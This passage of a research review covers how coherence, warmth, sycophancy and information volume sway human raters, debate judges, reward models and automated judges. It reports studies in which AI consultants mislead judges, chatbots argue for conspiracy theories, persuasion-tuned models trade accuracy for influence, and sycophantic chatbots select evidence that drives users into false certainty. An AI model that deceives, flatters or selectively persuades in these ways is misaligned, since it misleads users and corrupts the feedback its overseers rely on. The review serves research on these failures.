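More rounds did not obviously help. Human consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds on average and debates 2.7, even though the judges learned more from the debates. Longer questioning may still help, because the judges chose when to stop and probably continued longer in difficult cases. Some also stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues attribute 8% of the mistakes in consultancies and 25% of those in debates to deciding after a single round. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three and found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions during a debate or only read the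 transcript. This surprised them, because a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever is unclear.

None of this isolates the effect of coherence. A consultant has to defend the same answer throughout, whether it is true or false, so the judge can't use that consistency to tell whether the answer is true. Michael and colleagues' analysis of the mistakes also gives little support to the idea that style was the main problem. They read the roughly 25 human consultancies that had ended in a wrong verdict and assigned each at least one cause. In 52%, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They attributed only 8% to rhetoric and style. Researchers reading a transcript may underestimate how much style affected a judge, especially as people are often unaware of such influences, but missing evidence still seems to have been the more common cause.

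Dialogue A has the same gap, since it leaves out the prevalence and the false positive rate. A user who doesn't know that these figures matter has no reason to ask about them, but an opponent in a debate would have had a motive to bring them up.

Models may also get better at hiding such gaps. Khan and colleagues had a model generate up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model predicted a judge would find most convincing. As this selection became stronger, the accuracy of a GPT-4-Turbo judge rose in debates but fell in consultancies, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. They measured this trend only with language models as judges. The main hint that it also applies to human judges is that skilled human consultants misled them more than GPT-4 did in 2023. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4, so the 2023 figures for AI consultants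 may well be too optimistic.

Both experiments used fictional stories, so the judges began with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, with 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debates. Some judges held mainstream scientific views and others were sceptical of them. Debate again led to more accurate verdicts in both groups. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence in their wrong answer rose by 20.0% with consultancy, where they talked to a single AI advocate over several turns, and by 9.9% with debate.

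### Whether raters notice a dialogue getting worse

In Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, people's ratings of an AI's replies fell as the conversation went on, whereas they would be expected to rise if people simply trusted the AI more with each turn. The study used a negotiation training exercise in which a virtual character speaks 23 times after its greeting. For each of these turns, the researchers had one reply from the original human author and one from a version of Llama 3, a small language model they had trained on similar exercises. The 38 participants each went through about half of the turns, choosing the reply that fitted better and later rating both.

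Ratings of the human replies rose slightly over the dialogue, while ratings of the AI's replies fell. The AI lost 0.029 points per turn relative to the human author on a five-point scale of overall quality. From the first turn to the last, that adds up to

22 × 0.029 ≈ 0.64 points

Its replies also seemed less natural and less suited to the context as the dialogue continued. But when participants chose directly between replies, their preference for the human one did not grow significantly over time, though most preferred it in 20 of the 23 turns.

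This is good evidence that longer dialogues don't always make an AI look better, but its scope is narrow. The human ratings cover one scenario and one small model, and the model had a harder job than the human author. Each of its replies had to lead into a line the author had already written for the other speaker, which could make even a capable writer sound awkward. Lu and colleagues also did not ask whether anything was factually correct. The closest question they asked was whether a reply made good use of the scenario's background information, which the participants had in front of them. The AI's relative score on that question fell too, so people can notice some content problems when they have the means to check.

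Noticing that a reply is unnatural is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong. But a model that is losing track of a conversation may become both clumsy and inaccurate, and a rater who marks it down for clumsiness will then often be right about its accuracy. This may have happened with GPT-4 in the consultancy experiment, where 26% of the text it quoted from the stories was text it had already shown the judge, compared with 2% for human consultants. When GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly told lie is a strong clue to which side the consultant is on. Dialogue A has no such clue, because its last answer reads as naturally as its first.

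## How taking part in a conversation changes trust in its answers

The crowdworkers who labelled Anthropic's early training data rated their own conversations with the assistant, which they had helped to steer. Taking part could make a rater harder to fool, because a participant can ask about a doubtful step. It could also make wrong answers easier to accept, because the assistant responds to the rater's own worries, usually in a friendly tone, for as long as the rater keeps asking.

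The cleanest way to measure the effect of taking part would be to have one person hold a conversation and another read the transcript. Khan and colleagues came close with their debates, in which judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who only read. Most other experiments compare a conversation with an alternative that differs in several ways at once. The conversation may be more coherent, have a warmer tone, agree more with the user, or contain more information, and any of these could make people trust it more.

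### Conversation against a message or a dashboard

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest comparison of conversations with written messages. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Some other participants only read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the messages shifted opinions by about 7 points and conversations with the same models by about 10. The conversation's advantage was 2.94 points for GPT-4o (41% more than its message) and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5 (52% more). A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

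The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, though, while a 200-word message takes about one minute to read. The people who talked probably saw many more arguments, so the extra persuasion may have little to do with taking part. Political opinions also can't be scored as right or wrong, so a bigger shift in opinion does not mean people accepted more errors.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) used a task with right answers and kept the content more constant. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then could change their answers after seeing the prediction of an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, such as a chart of the facts that had influenced the prediction most. A third got the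 same five kinds from a scripted chatbot by picking questions from a menu. A fourth used a scripted chatbot that also referred to the facts each person had called important, and a fifth could type anything to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

| What participants saw | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong first answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
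| Prediction only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot, personalised | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

The first column of figures measures resistance to wrong advice. All four kinds of explanation lowered it significantly, so they all led to overreliance. The only significant difference among the four was between the GPT-4 chatbot and the dashboard. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant.

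Turning the dashboard into a scripted conversation therefore had little detectable effect on overreliance. The GPT-4 chatbot added both free questioning and fluent prose, and the experiment can't show which of them increased overreliance. Greater trust does not seem to be the reason, since people who used this chatbot reported slightly less trust than the other groups that received explanations. They were also significantly worse at naming the facts that had driven the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, which would fit these results, but they did not measure it directly.

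### More claims, including more false ones

The amount of information is the cause with the most evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective strategy, presenting as many facts and as much evidence as possible, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

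When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Participants could not check 25 claims during a nine-minute chat. To them, accumulating specifics looks like evidence of knowledge, much as a conversation that seems to deepen does, but in these conversations it went with more mistakes.

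False claims were not more persuasive in themselves. Telling one model to make up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it significantly more convincing. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, explains that a chatbot that has to keep supplying more facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

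The same study found that training on participants' reactions can make models more persuasive but slightly less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model to predict how far each reply would shift the participant's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

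Part of this evidence is correlational. Instructing a model to use facts changes its style as well as the number of claims it makes, and no condition varied only the number of claims.

### A warmer tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They took a chatbot's answers to six factual questions and made a warm version of each that kept the facts but added emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line. Each of the 199 participants saw either the warm or the neutral answers, half of which were wrong, and chose among four options. They could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

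Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Its effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same size but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers therefore treat the effect as a danger specific to wrong answers, but a simpler reading is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, which is possible because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong options.

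Whether participants checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the answer. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Neither warmth nor the correctness of the answer predicted who would check, so participants were not focusing their checks on the answers that needed them. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were not more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were, though they may have differed in other ways.

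Almost 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message and only read its answer, which appeared automatically. The experiment therefore mainly tests how the tone of a single answer in a chat window affects people. Warmth could matter more or less to someone who has been talking to the assistant for half an hour.

### Agreement with the user

A chatbot can also win approval by supporting what the user already half believes. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

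| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without its usual safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them. Participants' opinions of it matter more for preference labels. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also said they had learned more from the chatbot that argued for the theory, and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had promoted the theory, and by 0.37 when it had debunked it. Participants considered the two equally unbiased, although an automated fact-check gave the claims for the theories an average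 accuracy of 70 out of 100, compared with 79 for the claims against. The second experiment produced the same pattern.

Each participant saw only one version, but a developer who compared the two groups' ratings would have picked the version that misled people. Costello and colleagues suggest that the debunking chatbot was rated lower for challenging a theory that participants had chosen because they found it partly credible. Novelty may also explain the difference, since the case for a conspiracy theory contained more that people had not heard before.

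Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied agreement more directly. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy ahead of agreement, gave another no special instructions, and told two others to be agreeable, one more strongly than the other. In a separate test where a user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

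Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The questions were matters of opinion, so participants were not knowingly preferring wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed both the model's tone and how much it agreed. People may have disliked the way it disagreed. If so, a politer version could have been as accurate and received higher ratings.

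*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) removes tone from the comparison almost entirely. People tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot gave them examples that fitted their current guess, they became more confident and were less likely to find the rule than people who saw random examples. The bias came from which examples people saw and didn't require telling them anything false.

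### How agreement builds up over many turns

The effect of selected evidence can build up over a long exchange. In "delusional spiralling", people become extremely confident of outlandish beliefs after extended conversations with a chatbot. Allan Brooks, for instance, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and carried on even after he began to suspect the chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to find out whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

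The model has a user who is unsure which of two views is true, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately gathers two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true view and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
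3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π, it behaves sycophantically and reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The next round then begins.

Each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report for the false view raises its probability from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. The user is now more likely to state the false view in the next round, which gives a sycophantic chatbot another occasion to support it. Once she has heard 12 more reports for the false view than against it, the odds are

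1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1

and she is more than 99% sure of something untrue.

The participant calculates correctly, but she treats the reports as independent evidence when they partly depend on what she has just said. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than she thinks, as it would be if C. I. Lewis's witnesses had agreed on a story beforehand.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations with chatbots that differed in how often they were sycophantic, a rate called π. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an impartial chatbot, simulated users almost never became 99% sure of a false view. With one that was always sycophantic, half of them did, and the rate was significantly above the baseline even when π was 0.1. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said, misled fewer simulated users than a sycophantic one at every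 level tested.

Making the chatbot truthful helps but does not solve the problem, because it can still choose between its two pieces of evidence. Suppose the user states the false view. An impartial chatbot has a 40% chance of reporting something that supports it. A truthful but sycophantic one can do so unless both pieces point the other way, so its chance is

1 − 0.6² = 64%

Warning the user also helps. In another version of the model, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π as she goes along. She is misled much less often, particularly when π is high and the flattery is easy to spot. But for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, she still becomes sure of the false view significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. A truthful sycophantic chatbot does more harm to this wary user than a lying one, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

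The model leaves out tone and style and includes exactly one piece of information per round, so agreement alone produces the effect. This shows that the effect is possible, but gives little indication of how often real people are misled. The simulated user continues for 100 rounds without ever looking anything up, asking a friend or getting bored.

### When conversation improves accuracy

Talking with an agreeable chatbot can leave people better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people a range of 30 decision problems, from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

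Even so, chatting improved accuracy on the problems with right answers by 0.12 standard deviations. Across all the problems, it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that chatting would widen the gap. The gap narrowed most when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments. Time spent chatting made no difference, which suggests that people benefited from the content rather than the extra reflection.

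A more sycophantic version of the chatbot weakened this effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first model, which differed from an ordinary chatbot in the opposite direction, also got low ratings. Ordinary models are already quite agreeable, and perhaps users dislike a large change in either direction. Extra sycophancy did not earn better ratings than the default in either study.

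The debunking conversations also succeeded, reducing belief in conspiracy theories by 11 to 13 points. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points, twice the share that moved that far when the chatbot argued for the theory. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments hardly weakened debunking, but cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half. Some of that effect remained because the chatbot could still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, as the spiralling model predicts.

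In each of these successes, the chatbot brought in facts or objections that could change the user's mind. In dialogue A, the assistant adds only consequences of the 90% figure, so asking more questions gives the user more advice but no new reason to doubt that figure.

### What remains for coherence

None of these experiments was designed to vary coherence. The table shows which of the four possible causes differed in the main comparisons. "Possibly" means the design did not hold that cause constant.

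| Comparison | Coherence | Warmth | Agreement | Amount of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: conversation or message | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| He and colleagues: GPT-4 chatbot or dashboard | Possibly | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Yazan and colleagues: warm or neutral answers | No | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Costello and colleagues: for or against a theory | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
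| Naveed and Fain: accuracy-first or ordinary | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Chandra and colleagues: sycophantic or impartial | No | No | Yes | No |

At least one comparison comes close to isolating the effect of warmth, and at least one does so for agreement, but none does for coherence. Coherence may still contribute indirectly, because an assistant that keeps agreeing with a user whose view is stable will also be consistent with itself, so a participant could experience agreement as coherence. In dialogue A, the user has accepted the 90% figure and started to plan around it. By the third answer, repeating the figure matches both the user's view and the assistant's earlier turns, while the correction in dialogue B contradicts both.

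The end of the conspiracy experiments provides the best evidence on how a participant would take such a correction. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot went through its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. People can evidently give up a belief they acquired in a persuasive conversation minutes earlier. But the researchers had told these participants that the first chatbot was wrong, whereas the user in dialogue B has only the word of an assistant that has just admitted a mistake. Participants also rated the first chatbot before the correction, so their ratings cannot show whether an assistant gains or loses approval by correcting itself.

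## What reward models and automated judges learn to score

A preference label records which dialogue a rater chose but not why, so the labels used to train a reward model don't distinguish choices based on correctness from choices based on coherence. How much the model's score depends on each quality is determined partly by the raters and partly by which dialogues they compared.

### From choices to scores

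RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a number, its reward r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

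Suppose that correctness is either 0 or 1, that coherence runs from 0 to 3, and that raters choose as if they were using these weights:

r = 1.0 × correctness + 0.8 × coherence

Dialogue A is wrong but fully coherent, so it scores (0, 3). Dialogue B ends up right but contradicts itself on the way, so it scores (1, 1). Their rewards are

A: 1.0 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

B: 1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

The difference is 0.6, so raters choose A in 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 65% of comparisons.

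When two dialogues are equally coherent, these raters choose the correct one 73% of the time, and they value correctness more than one point of coherence. A wins more often than B because its two-point lead in coherence outweighs B's correctness, which would be true at any coherence weight above 0.5.

If the reward model can detect both qualities, it will recover roughly these weights given enough labels. Collecting more labels from similar raters makes the estimate of the 0.8 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. The raters chose B 35% of the time, but the reward model always scores A higher, so a developer who uses it to pick the better dialogue will always get A.

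Coherence can gain weight even when raters ignore it. Imagine raters who always choose the right answer, which is also the more coherent one in 70% of their comparisons. A reward model that can detect coherence but can't check facts will fit these labels best by giving the more coherent answer a 70% chance of winning. That takes a reward difference of

ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

In the lens model's terms, this reward model has learned the validity of coherence in its training data, whereas the reward model in the first example learned the weight that raters gave to coherence. This model's scores will mislead wherever coherence is less valid than it was in training.

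Some reward models score coherence and correctness separately. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) contrasts Skywork Reward, which applies the Bradley-Terry model to preference pairs, with Nemotron Reward, which predicts helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as distinct attributes. A developer could then give coherence no weight, but the correctness scores would still be biased if the people who provided them mistook coherence for truth.

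### Labels on the last turn

Raters normally judge only the last response, so both candidates follow the same earlier turns. Anything those turns contribute equally to the two rewards cancels out when the model subtracts one from the other. An earlier error therefore does not by itself put either candidate at a disadvantage, but it still affects the choice, because one candidate can fit the error while the other contradicts it.

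With the weights above, raters would choose the right third answer in the example only 35% of the time. If the assistant had said 9% from the start, however, the right third answer would also be the coherent one. It would score (1, 3), while an answer that switched to 90% would score (0, 1), and the right answer would win

1 / (1 + e^−2.6) ≈ 93%

of comparisons. The same raters with the same weights would reward accuracy after a good start and punish it after a bad one.

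A label on the last turn also doesn't show where a conversation went wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* gives the example of a user who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every flight it then proposes is wrong. The user's rejection of one shows that something is wrong, but not which of the assistant's earlier interpretations caused it.

The paper's remedy, Loci, estimates the probability that each earlier interpretation ruled out what the user wanted. In a controlled test at the highest error rate tried, Loci ranked a faulty interpretation first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. Even a method built to find the source of a failure often missed it, and an ordinary preference label contains much less information. Dialogue A doesn't even include a rejection to start from, because the user is satisfied.

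Labelling every step doesn't fully solve the problem either. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, points out that later steps inherit an error, so it makes little sense to call them right or wrong in isolation. It instead labels the whole chain of reasoning up to each step, and a chain that has contained an error stays labelled wrong. Under this rule, every answer in dialogue A counts as wrong, however well it follows from the one before, so consistency is no longer rewarded. But dialogue B would also count as wrong after its correction, so the correction would earn no credit.

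### Removing the question from a mathematics problem

The most direct tests of whether reward models respond to coherence or correctness use mathematics, where software can check the answers. They involve single multi-step solutions rather than multi-turn dialogues. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered parts of a reward model's input and measured how much the score changed.

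The study used four reward models. Two were from the Skywork series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The other two were built on Llama 3.1, one an outcome reward model, which scores a finished solution, and the other a process reward model, which scores each step. The problems came from five datasets, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition mathematics (OlympiadBench).

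For the tests of score changes, a language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the smaller Skywork model scored them with and without each alteration:

- **Removing the question** changed the scores least.
- **Removing half of the steps** changed them more, and losing the second half often mattered more than losing the first.
- **Removing all the steps**, so that only the final answer remained, changed them more than any other cut.
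- **Shuffling the questions**, so that each solution appeared under a different problem, caused moderate changes.
- **Renumbering the question**, by replacing its figures with random ones, caused larger changes than shuffling, especially on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the altered scores were still useful for choosing between solutions. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four datasets, with N = 16 for the Skywork models and N = 8 for the Llama models.

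| What the reward model received | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome | Llama process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Questions shuffled | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

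Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and that understanding the question matters less than people had assumed. The Llama columns are a better test of this than the Skywork columns. For Llama, selection with the outcome model added 10.4 points, and removing the question lost 3.0 of them, or nearly 30% of the benefit. For Skywork, removing the question lowered the score by at most 0.4 points, which seems to support the conclusion, but selection had added only two or three points because the language model writing those solutions already solved 64.4% of the problems without help.

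Shuffling the questions eliminated the benefit for both Llama models, so they clearly use the question when it is provided. Scores may hold up without the question partly because a worked solution often restates the problem, so a reward model can infer much of what is missing.

The renumbering result doesn't show whether reward models score coherence or correctness. A solution that was right for the old figures is usually wrong for the new ones, so a reward model that checked the mathematics perfectly would also change its score. To tell the two apart, a test would need wrong solutions that still fit the question and their own earlier steps, and Xu and colleagues made none.

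Their best evidence comes from removing all the steps. The final answer stays the same, but the score changes a lot, so it must depend on the visible working. This is not necessarily a fault, since lower confidence in a bare answer is reasonable when a reward model can't solve the problem itself.

Reward models also fail in different ways. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) repeated the shuffling test with the larger Skywork model and a process reward model from the Qwen family. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's hardly changed. Qwen's model checks for the first wrong step, and it may have found none because each step was still valid on its own. When Tiwari and colleagues instead added false assumptions to the reasoning, Qwen's model gave some solutions the maximum penalty and many others almost none. Skywork's penalties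 were weaker overall.

Rewording a solution or making it more or less wordy rarely moved the score from Skywork's or Qwen's model by more than 0.1, so ease of reading seems to have had little effect. Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that these models mainly detect "reasoning-style" fluency. Whether the solution fit the question affected the scores from Skywork's model but not those from Qwen's.

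### Why correctness labels can still reward coherence

Raters' taste can't fully explain these results. According to Xu and colleagues, such reward models are usually trained on examples labeled correct or incorrect, so nobody has to say which solution they prefer. The reward estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

Often no person labels the steps. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method in which a language model completes the solution from a given step, and the accuracy of the final answers becomes the label for that step. This avoids human taste, but a faulty step gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it.

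A reward model can still learn from such labels to give coherence a high weight, as in the example where the right answer was the more coherent one 70% of the time. In mathematics, a solution whose steps follow from one another is probably right more often than one whose steps don't. If detecting this coherence is easier for a reward model than checking the calculation, the model will come to rely on coherence.

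The balance of the training data is another possible cause. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, examined PRM800K, a widely used collection of labelled reasoning steps. They found that 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a whole solution incorrect. They argue that a reward model trained on such data one step at a time will too often score plausible steps as correct.

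One process reward model from the Qwen family recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones, a false positive rate of 69%. Not every model has this problem. GenPRM-7B, in the same comparison, caught 74% of wrong steps but recognised only 52% of correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the false positive rate on this benchmark from 69.3% to 47.1% by training on pairs of right and wrong steps. The drop supports their explanation, but they also added harder examples and changed the order of training, so correcting the imbalance between right and wrong steps may not account for all of it.

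False positives limit what a developer can gain by generating more candidates. Suppose a reward model simply passes or fails each solution and passes every right one. If a share p of the solutions are right and the false positive rate is α, then the chance that the selected solution is right approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

as the number of candidates grows. This has the same form as the earlier formula for a report from an unreliable source. If half of the solutions are right and the reward model passes 69% of the wrong ones, the limit is

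0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69) ≈ 59%

Beyond that point, additional candidates only give the developer more wrong solutions that the reward model approves of.

A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models on 977 prompts, using answers from eight language models. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model, or from that model's family, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect did not depend on the preference data used in training.

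A reward model trained on correctness labels may still inherit human tastes from the model it was built on. According to RLHFlow, the project behind the Llama reward models that Xu and colleagues tested, the process model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Meta had already trained that model on human preferences, so some of the tastes of Meta's raters could have carried over.

### Reward models that exceed their raters' bias

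Reward models that learn from preferences can have stronger biases than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features of single answers: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. Jargon is the closest of these to apparent deepening. The paper did not test coherence.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while leaving the rest as similar as possible. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, they had the model rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data.

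On average, people slightly disliked an increase in one of the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while the reward models clearly favoured it (+0.36). Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The disagreement rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was about 15% for lists, which people liked too.

The reward models had been trained on labels from raters other than the judges of these edited pairs. To find out what those raters preferred, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, the raters preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

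A preference of 54.4% seems too weak to explain the reward models' strong liking for jargon, but the Bradley-Terry model suggests how it could. It corresponds to a reward difference of only

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

When two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model that gives jargon a small positive weight picks the one with jargon every time, while raters with the same weight pick it 54% of the time. The researchers made the edited pairs as close to equal as they could, so even a slight bias could decide most comparisons.

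This doesn't explain why people's preferences reversed on the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that editing made the features more noticeable. Another possibility is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes from a writer or model that knows the subject, so raters who rewarded knowledge also rewarded jargon. People could tell that the edited answers had more jargon but no more knowledge, while the reward models apparently could not.

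If the bias came from the labeled training data, changing that data should change the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. The training data then had many more pairs in which the answer with jargon, for example, was labeled the worse one. After retraining, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models barely changed.

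The improvement was uneven. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The original reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers less often, so training them to avoid both features overcorrected. Training against coherence could overcorrect in the same way, and a developer would not want a reward model to penalise coherence itself, because it is often a real advantage.

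### Automated judges and long conversations

An automated judge doesn't need preference labels, because a developer tells it in words what to look for. Lambert reproduces an influential judge prompt from the MT-Bench benchmark, which lists factors to consider such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Accuracy is one of six listed factors, and a dialogue that only appears to deepen could score well on depth and detail. The prompt also includes an instruction not to let length affect the decision, but no instruction to check facts.

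Bharadwaj and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge their edited answers. About 75–85% of the time, these models chose the version that agreed excessively with the user, compared with about 50% for people. Telling an automated judge to be impartial therefore doesn't guarantee that its preferences will match people's.

Recent benchmarks test reward models and judges on longer exchanges. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is the record of an AI agent's work on a task, including the user's messages, the agent's replies, its use of tools such as a search engine, and the results. The pairs average 10.6 turns and reach 64. A panel of language models scored the trajectories to decide which one in each pair was better. Two people checked a sample and largely agreed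 with each other.

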